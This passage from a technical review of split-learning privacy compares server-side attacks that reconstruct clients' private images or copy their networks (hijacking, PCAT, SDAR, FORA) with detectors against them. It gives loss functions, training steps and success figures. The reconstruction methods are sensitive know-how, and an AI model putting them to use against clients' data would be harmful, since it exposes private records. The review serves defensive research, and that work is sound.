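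Even an 11% false-alarm rate is a serious problem if most servers are honest. If one server in 100 is malicious, the voting rule would catch it but would also accuse about 11 of the 99 honest ones, so only one alarm in twelve would be real. Where the table shows zero false alarms in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Waiting for a more reliable detection result gives the attacker more time. Under the fast rule, the attacker's reconstructions were little more than noise. Under the voting rule, reconstructions of CIFAR images still lacked the originals' distinguishing features, but those of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were more accurate. An attack stopped partway can therefore still reveal information about simple images.

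The test slows training for the client, from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10. Erdoğan and colleagues found no consistent loss of accuracy when a tenth of the batches were fake. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 64.2% without the test and between 62.6% and 66.4% with it, depending on how many labels they randomised. Fu and colleagues object that an honest server does not know which batches are fake, so it trains its own layers on wrong labels. That must do some harm, but in these short runs the harm was too small to separate from random variation.

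### Comparing gradients by label

Fu and colleagues propose a detector, the Gradients Scrutinizer, that uses the labels the client already has instead of sending fake data. In honest training, two pictures of cats tend to produce more similar gradients than a picture of a cat and one of a lorry, because the network needs to change in similar ways to classify both cats correctly. In hijacked training, the gradient comes from a loss that doesn't use labels, so this difference should largely disappear.

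At every step, the client computes the cosine similarity between each pair of gradients in the batch and sorts the pairs into those with the same label and those with different labels. It then calculates three quantities:

- The gap G is the average similarity of same-label pairs minus that of different-label pairs.
- The fitting error E measures how far the two averages stray from smooth quadratic curves over time. Adversarial training is less stable than ordinary training, so its averages jump around more.
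- The overlap V is the share of the combined range of similarities that the two groups have in common, after the most extreme values have gone.

The client combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(6(G^0.8 · Ê · V̂ − 0.8)), with Ê = −log(9E + e⁻³) and V̂ = −log(0.1V + e⁻¹).

A score below 0.49 counts as hijacking. With no gap, the score is about 0.01. Even with perfectly smooth curves and no overlap, the gap has to reach about 0.19 for the server to pass. Fu and colleagues chose these constants on Fashion-MNIST and used them unchanged on the other datasets, which is a better test than tuning them for each one.

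They also offer a proof that hijacked gradients have the same average for every label, because the label does not appear in L_f. This does not follow, because the gradient still depends on the image. Pictures of ships differ systematically from pictures of frogs, so the averages for two classes can differ even if the loss never uses the labels. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments, where the gap between hijacked and honest training was large.

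The detector starts at step 50 and uses a window of ten steps, so the earliest it can detect a hijacking server is step 59. It did so at that step on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet. The table gives the structural similarity of the attacker's reconstructions at detection and at the end of an uninterrupted attack.

| Dataset | Stopped by the detector | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 0.75 |
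| CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.45 |

The threshold that He and colleagues used for a recognisable image was 0.3, so the stopped attacks had revealed essentially nothing. The detector gave similar results for three parallel forms of split learning, including SplitFed, and for different split points.

The detector also caught servers that disguised the attack by mixing honest and false gradients. In one experiment, the honest gradient had a weight of 80% and the false one 20%, and the detector still recognised the attack on all four datasets. Mixing also weakened the attack. Without any detector, the structural similarity on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.70 to 0.43. SplitGuard likewise detected every run in which the server averaged the honest and adversarial losses.

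The Scrutinizer needs enough pairs of images with the same label. With ten equally common classes, about 200 of the 2,016 pairs in a batch of 64 images share a label, but only about 12 of the 120 pairs in a batch of 16 do. Fu and colleagues found that similarities fluctuated more and detection became less reliable with batches of 16, while a batch of 32 made no obvious difference. Uneven classes also weakened detection on MNIST, though not on CIFAR-10. Both SplitGuard and the Scrutinizer assume that the task is classification, so neither applies directly to a network that predicts a number such as a patient's blood pressure.

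### Learning what honest gradients look like

*SplitOut* (Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues, 2023) replaces hand-built scores with a standard method for finding outliers. Before split training starts, the client trains a complete copy of the network for a single pass over 1% of its data and keeps the gradients as examples of what an honest server would send. During split training, the client compares each new gradient with these examples.

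The comparison uses the local outlier factor, which asks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. Leaving aside a small correction for points that are very close together, let ρ(p) be 1 divided by the average distance from a point p to its k nearest neighbours. Then

LOF(p) = (average of ρ over the neighbours of p) / ρ(p).

A value near 1 means that p fits in with its neighbours, and a much larger value means that it is an outlier. The client raises the alarm if most of the last ten gradients are outliers. Honest gradients formed a dense cluster with false ones scattered around it, even though distances often become uninformative when points have thousands of coordinates.

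SplitOut detected every run of the hijacking attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did so within 1.1% to 1.3% of the first pass, or about ten batches, as soon as its window of ten gradients was full. False alarms occurred in 0%, 0%, 2% and 14% of honest runs respectively. These rates are close to those of SplitGuard's voting rule, but SplitGuard needed more than half a pass to reach a decision. Erdoğan and colleagues report that the false alarms on the CIFAR sets disappeared when the client used more of its data for the preliminary training. When the server averaged the honest and adversarial losses, SplitOut missed 2% of attacks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

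In tests, SplitOut also caught every run of a related attack, in which the server steers the client's network towards a code that reveals a hidden trigger, such as a small white square. The finished network behaves normally until somebody adds the trigger to an image. A server can therefore use false gradients for more than stealing images, and clients can look for both attacks in the same way.

SplitOut requires the client to run the entire network, which split learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Running seven to nine batches is a small burden for a hospital with a good computer, but it could be impossible for a sensor or for a small company adapting a large language model. The client also needs to know the server's architecture, at least roughly. When the client's local copy had 1.8 million weights and the real network had 3.3 million, SplitOut still detected every attack, but it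 needed more than half of the client's data to keep false alarms low on the CIFAR datasets. With 75% of the data, the false-alarm rates were 4% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on CIFAR-100.

Another weakness of all the tests is that they assume the attack begins with the first batch. A client that learned what honest gradients look like from its first pass may misjudge honest gradients later, because they change as the network improves. Erdoğan and colleagues say that SplitGuard and the Scrutinizer share this limitation, and leave attacks that start after a period of honest training to future work. Fu and colleagues have also found a way to evade SplitGuard, and *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a federated learning attack that leaves no conspicuous trace in the weights or gradients that a client can inspect.

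### Proof instead of statistics

In 2025, Shabbir and colleagues still cited SplitGuard, the Gradients Scrutinizer and SplitOut. A newer idea is to make the server prove that it has carried out its assigned computation.

*Verifiable Split Learning via zk-SNARKs* (Alaa, González Ferreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses short cryptographic proofs that let one party show it has carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The client attaches a proof to the smashed data, and the server attaches one to the gradients. A trusted outside party generates the proofs and another checks them. If a proof is missing or wrong, the recipient discards the message. Because the check does not depend on what typical gradients look like, it would avoid false alarms when a network is merely learning slowly.

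Alaa and colleagues prove an equation of the form W′ = W + K·U for the values at the split layer, where W and W′ are the values before and after an update, U is the private update and K is a weight. This shows that the addition was done correctly, but not where U came from. A gradient from a discriminator satisfies the equation just as well as one from the agreed task. To rule out hijacking, a proof would have to cover the server's entire backward pass, from the agreed loss through every layer of g, which is a far larger computation. The design as it stands therefore does not replace the statistical tests against this attack, although it is partly meant to protect against servers that manipulate gradients.

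### The attack with and without a detector

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* compares the hijacking attack with FORA, a passive attack, on CIFAR-10 with the network cut after its second layer. Without a detector, the two attacks reconstructed images about equally well. With the Gradients Scrutinizer running, the hijacking server's score fell below the threshold, the client stopped training, and the attacker got no usable images. The detector did not flag FORA, which sends the client only honest gradients.

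In this comparison, the Scrutinizer started at iteration 450, much later than the step 50 that Fu and colleagues used, because a poorly trained network can mislead it. It still caught the attack in time on CIFAR-10. But on simple images such as MNIST, where the attack needs about 1,000 iterations, the server would be almost halfway through before the client began checking.

*LightSplit* (2026) also treats hijacking as detectable and considers passive reconstruction the main practical threat. That ranking is reasonable for clients who run one of these detectors on a classification task with well-sized batches, but not for clients who run none. Alaa and colleagues note that current split-learning procedures have no built-in way to confirm that the other party did the agreed computation.

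## What does the server's own half of the network reveal?

The hijacking attack replaces the server's real layers g with the attacker's own networks. An honest-but-curious server keeps g, which never processes raw records but adapts at every training step to the output of the client's layers f. Gao and Zhang (2023) showed in *PCAT* ("pseudo-client attack") that a server can use g to build a working copy of f from a few labelled examples.

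The server has to know the learning task and hold labelled examples for it, 0.1% to 5% as many as the client has. It does not have to know the architecture of f, the client's function. Gao and Zhang also assume that both sides use the same optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Their first target is f, and their second is the private images. They imagine a company with data and a company with computers training a model together for profit. If the company with computers can copy f, it can run the model alone and keep all the revenue.

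### Training a surrogate against frozen layers

The basic version of the attack starts after split training has finished. The server connects a randomly initialised surrogate f̃ to the final g and trains only f̃, using its own labelled data. The full version runs during split training, and each step goes as follows.

1. The client sends its smashed data Z = f(X) and the labels Y.
2. The server picks a batch X′ from its own data with the same labels, so that Y′ = Y.
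3. It runs both Z and Z̃ = f̃(X′) through the current g and computes two separate losses, L = ℓ(g(Z), Y) and L̃ = ℓ(g(Z̃), Y′).
4. It works backwards from L̃ and adjusts only the surrogate's weights θ̃, using ∂L̃/∂θ̃ = ∂L̃/∂Z̃ · ∂Z̃/∂θ̃.
5. It works backwards from L, adjusts g and sends the client the true gradient ∂L/∂Z.

The factor ∂L̃/∂Z̃ is computed by backpropagating through g, so it gives the surrogate information that g has learned from the client's data. The client receives the same messages as in ordinary training.

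Zhu and colleagues, whose attack SDAR has a similar step, give two reasons for freezing g. The protocol requires the server to update g only on the client's data, and a frozen g forces the surrogate to produce codes that g can already use. If g were trained along with the surrogate, the two networks could converge on a new code unrelated to the client's.

Matching the labels in step 2 makes the gradients for f and f̃ more alike. On CIFAR-10, with 100 images per class, this cut the accuracy gap between the surrogate and the real network from 9.06 to 6.01 points. The server can also skip the earliest batches, when g is still unstable and can push the surrogate in the wrong direction. On MNIST, with one image per class, starting the surrogate's training at batch 100 raised its accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%. Gao and Zhang recommend starting when the real network's loss begins to fall.

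### Why the whole sequence helps

The clearest demonstration used ten images, one of each MNIST digit, with the network cut after its second layer. A complete network trained on those ten images alone reached 51.3% accuracy. Information from the server's weights raised accuracy to 83.1% for a surrogate trained against the final g and to 90.7% for one trained alongside g. The real network, trained on 60,000 images, reached 99.2%.

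Gao and Zhang say that training alongside g helps because a series of intermediate targets guides the surrogate more precisely than the final target does. Liu and colleagues say it makes the surrogate follow the client's own path through training, so the surrogate is less likely to settle on a solution with different internal features.

This could work because each version of g constrains the code differently. Suppose the client encodes an image as the pair (3, 1), and the final g uses only the sum of the two numbers. A surrogate that encodes the image as (1, 3) or (2, 2) gets the same prediction, so the loss doesn't push it toward (3, 1). But if an earlier g used twice the first number plus the second, the client's code would give 7, while the other two would give 5 and 6. Of all the codes that add up to 4, only (3, 1) also gives 7 under the earlier g. In practice, the surrogate trains against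 these versions one after another while f keeps changing, so the sequence makes a match more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Some of the measured advantage may come from matching the labels, because the basic version picks its batches at random. Gao and Zhang separated the two effects in a simpler experiment, in which a small-data model copied the predictions of a complete MNIST classifier. Both models received the same 100 images, so label matching played no part. The small-data model's accuracy was 73.5% without the classifier's help, 82.1% when it learned from the finished classifier, and 88.4% when it learned from the classifier throughout training.

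### How close the copies came

The table gives the accuracy of the whole network when a surrogate replaces the client's first two layers. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| What the server trains | MNIST, 5 images per class | CIFAR-10, 250 per class | Tiny ImageNet, 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete network on its own data | 63.4% | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| A surrogate against the final g | 91.7% | 85.6% | 69.8% |
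| A surrogate alongside g | 96.9% | 89.5% | 73.5% |

Gao and Zhang summarise their best results as gaps between the copy and the real network. With a one-layer client, the gaps were 0.20 points on MNIST, 2.10 on CIFAR-10 and 1.33 on Tiny ImageNet. With a two-layer client and more data, they were 1.09, 4.78 and 3.49. (The 4.78 seems to be a slip, since the accuracies they report, 93.20% and 89.42%, differ by 3.78.)

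UnSplit, the attack that searches for the client's weights and inputs without public data, did much worse. With one layer, its gaps were 4.25 points on MNIST and 27.31 on CIFAR-10. With two layers, they were 34.70 and 48.88. The comparison is not exact, because UnSplit's target network on CIFAR-10 was only 71% accurate, against 93.2% for PCAT's, and UnSplit had no labelled data, although it knew the client's architecture. A "layer" in PCAT is also a whole block, which in the CIFAR-10 network means two convolutions and a pooling step. That may be why UnSplit's copies look worse here than in the tests by Erdoğan and colleagues.

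PCAT's results depend heavily on how much data the server has. With 50 images per class instead of 250, its copy of a two-layer client on CIFAR-10 was 14.6 points less accurate than the real network. With 10 per class, the copy's accuracy was 49%. The copy was also less accurate when the client was deeper, falling on Tiny ImageNet from 79.0% with one client layer to 68.6% with four.

The server did almost as well without knowing the client's architecture, as long as its surrogate was large enough. On MNIST, the surrogate was 97.2% accurate with the client's own architecture, 97.1% with a more complex one and 73.6% with a simpler one.

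There is evidence that g holds knowledge learned from the private data, because it helps the server recognise a class it has no examples of. When the server's MNIST images included no 3s, a network trained on those images alone could not recognise a 3, but the surrogate attached to g recognised 95% of them. When its CIFAR-10 images included no deer, the surrogate attached to g recognised 70% of deer, compared with 95% for the real network. The surrogate only has to learn how the client encodes strokes and textures, which it can do from other classes, because g can already tell a 3 from an 8.

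The surrogate's training also does not directly use the smashed data. A defence that makes the smashed data reveal less of the image but leaves g accurate therefore does little to stop the server from copying the function, though it may still make the inputs harder to reconstruct.

### From a copied function to images

To reconstruct images, the server trains a decoder on the finished surrogate and applies it to the client's smashed data. The result is usually coarse because the server has few images, so Gao and Zhang add a refinement step. The server starts with the decoder's output as x̂ and adjusts it to reduce the difference between f̃(x̂) and the real smashed data f(x), keeping f̃ fixed. Unlike UnSplit, this step searches only for the image and starts from a rough reconstruction.

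PCAT's reconstructions were clearer than UnSplit's on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the server could reconstruct images from classes missing from its data. Gao and Zhang give the structural similarity (SSIM) only as curves, but *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* later measured PCAT's SSIM on CIFAR-10 at four split points. The scores were 0.85, 0.64, 0.29 and 0.12 from the shallowest split to the deepest, falling below He and colleagues' threshold of 0.3 at the third. On photographs of faces, PCAT scored 0.33 at the shallowest split and 0.09 at the deepest.

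Reconstruction gets worse with depth much faster than function copying does. Gao and Zhang leave open how to attack a client whose layers cannot be inverted.

### Does the attack need private data?

Researchers disagree about what data PCAT requires the server to have. Gao and Zhang write that the server can collect its examples "from any public sources". *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* objects that the attack "unduly depends" on part of the private data, which would defeat the purpose of split learning. Zhu and colleagues say, more cautiously, that the server's data can be a subset of the client's.

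Both sides are partly right, because most of the experiments do not match the stated assumption. Gao and Zhang define two cases, one in which the server's examples come from the private training set and one in which the two sets do not overlap. All the accuracies in the table above come from the first case, as do all the reconstructions for which they give the source of the server's images. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* also used the first case, giving PCAT 5% of the private images on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the face dataset.

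The attack works without overlap, at least for copying the function. On MNIST, with ten non-overlapping images per class, the copy was 98.0% accurate against 99.0% for the real network, as good as the result with 25 private images per class. On CIFAR-10, with a one-layer client and 20 non-overlapping images per class, the gap was 10.4 points. There is no matching run with 20 private images, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the lack of overlap. Gao and Zhang also changed the source of the CIFAR-10 attacker's data from private images to other CIFAR-10 images, then to an even mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and finally to ImageNet alone. The copy became less accurate with each change.

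PCAT therefore doesn't require private data, but the main reported gaps are for a server that already has a sample of the client's records, which is a much stronger attacker than one with only public images. Evidence on how well the weaker attacker can reconstruct private data has to come from later work.

### A compatible code is not the same code

PCAT's loss never compares f̃(X′) with f(X), so the surrogate can use any code that g accepts, like the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 2) above. This matters little to a server that wants to run the model alone, but it can make the decoder fail.

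Gao and Zhang's measurements show that a surrogate can remain an accurate copy even when its codes match the client's less closely or its reconstructions get worse. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate built from residual blocks instead of plain convolutions gave a copy that was 85.0% accurate, about four points below the one with the client's own design. But the mean squared difference between its codes and the client's was almost four times as large, at 0.0511 against 0.0134. On Tiny ImageNet, the client added random noise to its smashed data. With the strongest noise, the copy's accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.5%, while the reconstruction error became ten times larger. Gao and Zhang suggest that noise slows the real network's training and lets the surrogate keep up.

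*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* also finds that PCAT produces codes that suit the server's layers but does not imitate the client's behaviour. More data does not necessarily solve this problem. Zhu and colleagues' basic method, which is close to PCAT without label matching or the late start, failed on ResNet-20 even though their server held far more images (none of them private) than Gao and Zhang's.

### Later surrogates

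Shabbir and colleagues list PCAT under "functionality stealing", separately from other kinds of reconstruction attack, and the first improvement to it concerned stealing the function rather than reconstructing images. A client can defend itself by giving the server false labels, such as consistently labelling cats as "dogs". The last layers of g then learn these labels, and a surrogate trained with true labels gets misleading gradients. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) counter this with an improved PCAT in *Functionality and Data Stealing by Pseudo-Client Attack and Target Defenses*. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the server replaces those last layers with new ones, keeps the middle layers, and trains several candidate models in parallel to find the best match. This protects the theft of the function against false labels, but does not by itself bring the surrogate's code closer to the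 client's, since a task loss still guides the training. A client can also exploit the surrogate's dependence on g. In *Model Rake* (2025), the client trains two sets of first layers so that a surrogate drifts towards their average and matches neither.

Surrogates attached to the server's layers can also be used for membership inference, where the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the client trained on it. A compatible code may be enough for this. Membership inference usually requires querying the whole network, which the server cannot do. Liu and colleagues describe two attacks that avoid this problem. One connects a publicly trained feature extractor to the server's layers and fine-tunes it on similar data. The other, KTMIA, attaches surrogate clients to a frozen g. Both look for signs of memorisation in the combined network's predictions, so they do not need a decoder.

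MAERA (2025) addresses the mismatch between the surrogate's codes and the client's. According to Liu and colleagues, it argues that a surrogate trained with a task loss can do the same job as the client but leave a "feature space gap" that makes reconstructions lose meaningful detail. After split training has converged, MAERA adds a discriminator that compares the surrogate's codes with the client's real smashed data, and trains the surrogate to make the two indistinguishable. PCAT, by contrast, uses the smashed data only after the surrogate is trained.

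## What do adversarial networks add to a passive attack?

A surrogate trained only through the server's layers can learn any representation those layers accept, and a decoder trained on that representation may fail on the client's. But the server also receives the client's real representations, called smashed data, with every batch, so it accumulates a large sample of them. SDAR and FORA, two passive attacks published soon after PCAT, use this sample to train the surrogate to produce representations that a discriminator cannot distinguish from the client's. The attacks remain passive because the client receives only honest gradients.

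### Why the basic attack fails

SDAR (simulator decoding with adversarial regularization) starts from the basic attack that failed on ResNet-20, in which the surrogate f̃ trains only against the server's frozen layers g. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the auxiliary images X′, but the evidence fits equally well with f̃ having learned a different code from the client's network f. The auxiliary and private images came from the same benchmark, so they differed little, and comparing the decoder's error on f̃(X′) with its error on f(X) changes both the images and the network. Testing the decoder on f̃'s codes for fresh images would help separate the explanations, since it would fail there if overfitting were the whole problem but succeed if the only problem were a mismatch of codes. More public data would fix overfitting but not a mismatch.

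In the slides for their conference talk, Zhu and colleagues describe two ways the surrogate attack can fail. A surrogate that classifies well with g may not produce the same codes as the client, and a decoder that inverts the surrogate may not invert the client. SDAR uses a separate discriminator to reduce each mismatch directly.

### A discriminator for codes

The code discriminator D₁ trains with the client's codes f(X) as real items and the surrogate's codes f̃(X′) as imitations. The surrogate lowers a combined loss,

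L_f̃ = ℓ(g(f̃(X′)), Y′) − λ₁ log D₁(f̃(X′)),

where the left-hand term is the classification loss through the frozen g, as in PCAT, and the other is the adversarial loss.

Zhu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.02. When D₁ does no better than guessing, the adversarial term is about 0.02 × 0.69, or 0.014. They wanted this term to affect training without dominating the classification loss.

The two loss terms exclude different wrong codes. In the earlier example, a client encodes an image as the pair (3, 1), and g uses only the sum. Suppose the client's first number is always the larger. A surrogate that swaps the numbers gives g the same sums, so the classification loss stays the same. But D₁ then receives pairs such as (1, 3), which never occur in the client's data, and learns to score them low, so its gradient pushes the surrogate away from the swap. Conversely, g can rule out a sign-reversed code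 that D₁ would accept, as long as the task depends on the sign. Together, the two terms fail to exclude a wrong code only if it changes neither the distribution nor the predictions.

### A discriminator for images

The decoder trains on pairs of f̃(x′) and x′, so nothing in the basic attack adapts it to the client's real codes. Zhu and colleagues noticed that its failed reconstructions did not look like photographs, and that a network could easily tell them from real images. The image discriminator D₂ does this. Its real items are the auxiliary images X′, and its imitations are the decoder's reconstructions of private images, f̃⁻¹(f(X)). The decoder lowers

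L_dec = MSE(f̃⁻¹(f̃(X′)), X′) − λ₂ log D₂(f̃⁻¹(f(X))).

The server therefore also trains the decoder on the private smashed data. This is unusual because the server does not have the original private images to compare the outputs against, but it can still penalise outputs that do not look like natural images.

D₂ tests only whether an image is plausible, so a decoder could satisfy it by turning every ship into a sharp photograph of a different ship. This is a reason to give D₂ a small weight, and λ₂ is only 0.00001.

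### Labels as conditions

In vanilla split learning the server knows the label of every private image, so SDAR gives the labels to the decoder and both discriminators. Each network turns the label into a list of 50 numbers, expands the list into an extra map of the same height and width as the smashed data, and processes the map with the rest of its input. D₁ can then compare the surrogate's codes with the client's within each class, such as cats, as well as overall. The decoder can use the label to fill in detail that the smashed data have lost.

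Put together, one iteration runs as follows.

1. The server receives f(X) and Y, updates g, and returns the true gradient, as the protocol requires.
2. It draws a batch of auxiliary images with their labels, encodes them with f̃, and runs the codes through g.
3. It adjusts f̃ to lower L_f̃, and D₁ to separate the two sets of codes.
4. It adjusts the decoder to lower L_dec, and D₂ to separate reconstructions from real images.
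5. It applies the decoder to f(X) and keeps the result.

### What SDAR recovered

Zhu and colleagues trained each network for 20,000 iterations, with 128 images per batch on most datasets, and repeated every experiment five times. They reimplemented PCAT from its published description because its code was not public, and gave it the same auxiliary data and the same surrogate and decoder designs. The table shows the mean squared error of the reconstructions with ResNet-20 cut after its seventh block. STL-10 contains larger photographs, 96 pixels on each side.

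| Dataset | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit | SDAR, U-shaped | PCAT, U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 | 0.0247 | 0.0947 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0220 | 0.0430 | 0.0720 | 0.0227 | 0.0938 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.0300 | 0.0484 | 0.0786 | 0.0348 | 0.1085 |
| STL-10 | 0.0340 | 0.0747 | 0.0698 | 0.0323 | 0.0925 |

Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a blank image in the average colour would have a mean squared error of about 0.063. PCAT's error of 0.0568 is only slightly better than that, and UnSplit's 0.0663 is slightly worse. SDAR's 0.0212 is about a third of the blank image's error, but it still means a typical error of about 37 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, so its reconstructions are recognisable pictures with visible faults. Reconstructions are much closer to the originals at shallower cuts. PCAT's best result on CIFAR-10 was 0.0237,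 at the shallowest of the four cuts tested (after block 4), which is slightly worse than SDAR's result at the deepest.

*LightSplit*, the 2026 defence paper, independently reran SDAR against undefended U-shaped training with the cut after block 4. It measured an error of 0.0076, close to the 0.0085 that Zhu and colleagues had reported for the same setting, and a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.83. *LightSplit* calls SDAR the state of the art among passive attacks.

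In the U-shaped form, SDAR drops the label conditions and trains another surrogate, h̃, for the client's last layers. To stop h̃ from memorising the auxiliary data, it randomly replaces some of the auxiliary labels, with a probability of 20% for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Without this step h̃ overfits, f̃ drifts from the client's code, and the reconstructions get worse. With it, the error on CIFAR-10 is only a little higher than in the vanilla form, while PCAT's is worse than a blank image. (The same surrogate also gives the server the private labels, which a later section covers.)

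Adversarial training has drawbacks in the U-shaped form. The attack failed to converge in fewer than five trials in total, and Zhu and colleagues restarted those with new random weights. They also tried several values of λ₁ and of the replacement probability and kept the best for each dataset. A real server could not choose that way because it has no private images against which to measure the error. They respond that the server can rerun the attack on stored smashed data and keep all the results. Storage is no obstacle, since the smashed data from a whole CIFAR-10 run at this cut take up about 42 gigabytes at four bytes per number, but someone would have to pick the best images by eye.

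The attack becomes only slightly less accurate when several clients hold different data. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues divided the 200 classes among clients who took turns training with the server. The error rose from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0383 with two and 0.0419 with ten. The error with ten clients was still lower than PCAT's error with one. The server also knows which client sent each batch, so it could collect separate auxiliary data for each client.

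### The code discriminator does most of the work

The ablation removed parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter. It used CIFAR-10 with the cut after block 7, in the vanilla form.

| Code discriminator | Image discriminator | Labels as conditions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.0212 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.0579 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.0234 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.0607 |
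| Yes | Yes | No | 0.0229 |

Without the code discriminator, SDAR is no better than PCAT. Removing the image discriminator worsens the result by 0.0022, and removing the label conditions worsens it by 0.0017. These differences are close to the standard deviation between runs (0.0015 to 0.0021 in these settings), so both parts probably help a little, but five runs are too few to be sure.

D₂ may contribute so little because its learning rate was very low. Zhu and colleagues set it to λ₂ times the surrogate's, which comes to 0.00000001. If they trained D₂ with Adam, the optimizer they used for the main network, each step would change a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, so no weight could move by much more than 0.0002 over 20,000 iterations. D₂ would then have stayed close to its random starting point, and the ablation would be weak evidence of what a well-trained image discriminator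 could do.

The small effect of the labels is more surprising, because matching codes class by class should rule out far more wrong surrogates than matching them as a whole. A likely reason is that the classification loss already uses the labels, so conditioning on them only repeats information that has reached the surrogate through g.

### How close SDAR comes to hijacking

Zhu and colleagues also ran Pasquini and colleagues' hijacking attack on CIFAR-10 with the same cut. They compare the attacks using error curves and sample images, and describe SDAR's images as only slightly worse than the hijacking attack's and much better than PCAT's. The network's loss on its real task fell much faster under SDAR, as one would expect when the client receives gradients from that task.

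The comparison may overstate SDAR's advantage over the hijacking attack. For fairness, Zhu and colleagues gave the hijacking server the same network designs as SDAR, so its pilot network was as deep as the client's 15-layer network. The hijacking attack might have done better with a simple pilot network, as Pasquini and colleagues advise.

Passive attacks are also hard to detect, but newer active attacks have narrowed that advantage. Liu and colleagues describe two, SIA and SplitSpy. SIA trains a model for the real task alongside the hijacking, so that the client's network also learns useful features. SplitSpy targets clients who send fake batches with wrong labels to detect hijacking, as in SplitGuard. It uses its own model to find the samples with the highest prediction errors, returns honest gradients for those, and sends hijacking gradients for the rest.

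### FORA: matching codes without labels or the server's layers

SDAR still needs labelled auxiliary data, and every auxiliary image must belong to one of the client's classes, because otherwise g has no meaningful loss for it. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a passive attack could work with only unlabelled images. FORA, the attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, works without labels at shallow and moderate cuts.

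The idea behind FORA is that a network's smashed data reveal which parts of an image it attends to, which the paper calls its representation preference. The server initialises a surrogate before split training starts and trains it in parallel with the client, using only the smashed data and its own images. The surrogate's loss has two parts,

L_f̃ = log(1 − D(f̃(X′))) + MMD(f̃(X′), f(X)),

and neither contains a label or the server's layers. The left-hand part is an adversarial loss from a code discriminator D. The other is the multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy.

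Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two collections. It needs a kernel, a function k(u, v) that measures how similar two items are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖u − v‖²/2s²), which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. Let z₁ and z₂ be random codes from the client and z̃₁ and z̃₂ random codes from the surrogate. Then

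MMD² = E[k(z₁, z₂)] + E[k(z̃₁, z̃₂)] − 2E[k(z₁, z̃₁)],

where E is the average over random draws. If the two collections have the same distribution, a code is on average as similar to the other collection as to its own, and the three terms cancel.

Suppose the client's codes are 0 and 2, and the surrogate's are both 1. Both averages are 1, so comparing only averages would show no difference. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the average similarity is 0.57 among the client's codes (counting each code's similarity to itself), 1 among the surrogate's, and 0.61 between the two collections. MMD² is therefore about 0.35, and spreading out the surrogate's codes would reduce it.

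The result depends on the width. With a width of 10, all these codes look nearly identical and MMD² falls to 0.00007. With a width of 0.1, codes that are 1 apart count as completely unlike, and so do codes that are 5 apart, so the measure gives almost no hint of which way to move. The multi-kernel version avoids having to guess the right width by using a weighted average of several kernels,

k = Σⱼ βⱼkⱼ, with βⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ βⱼ = 1.

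MMD has no network to train, so it avoids the risk of a discriminator learning too slowly or too quickly relative to the surrogate. But MMD measures similarity with fixed kernels, while a discriminator can learn which differences matter. FORA's experiments always use both, so they do not show how much each one contributes.

FORA trains its decoder only after split training ends, when the surrogate has stopped changing, so the decoder learns from fixed representations. SDAR's decoder has to keep adapting as the surrogate changes to match the client. But SDAR produces reconstructions from early in training, while FORA produces none until split training is over.

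### FORA's results

*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* tested FORA in a setting that was harder than SDAR's in one respect, because the server's auxiliary images came from a different collection than the client's private images. For a client training MobileNet (a compact image classifier) on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the server had 5,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and draws partly on ImageNet. The researchers removed any images that overlapped with CIFAR-10. For a client training ResNet-18 to recognise smiles in 162,770 CelebA photographs, the server had 10,000 faces from FFHQ. In both cases, the surrogate used a different type of network from the client's.

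PCAT had a share of the private images. On CelebA, that share was about 16,000 images, more than FORA's whole auxiliary set. The table gives SSIM (higher is better for the attacker) and LPIPS (lower is better).

| Dataset and cut | SSIM, UnSplit | SSIM, PCAT | SSIM, FORA | LPIPS, UnSplit | LPIPS, PCAT | LPIPS, FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, layer 1 | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.926 | 0.677 | 0.219 | 0.120 |
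| CIFAR-10, layer 2 | 0.101 | 0.642 | 0.830 | 0.689 | 0.432 | 0.252 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 3 | 0.104 | 0.291 | 0.622 | 0.741 | 0.615 | 0.381 |
| CIFAR-10, layer 4 | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.030 | 0.722 | 0.676 | 0.628 |
| CelebA, layer 1 | 0.137 | 0.333 | 0.485 | 0.804 | 0.634 | 0.320 |
| CelebA, layer 2 | 0.170 | 0.316 | 0.476 | 0.747 | 0.653 | 0.381 |
| CelebA, layer 3 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.793 | 0.731 | 0.509 |
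| CelebA, layer 4 | 0.084 | 0.092 | 0.192 | 0.804 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

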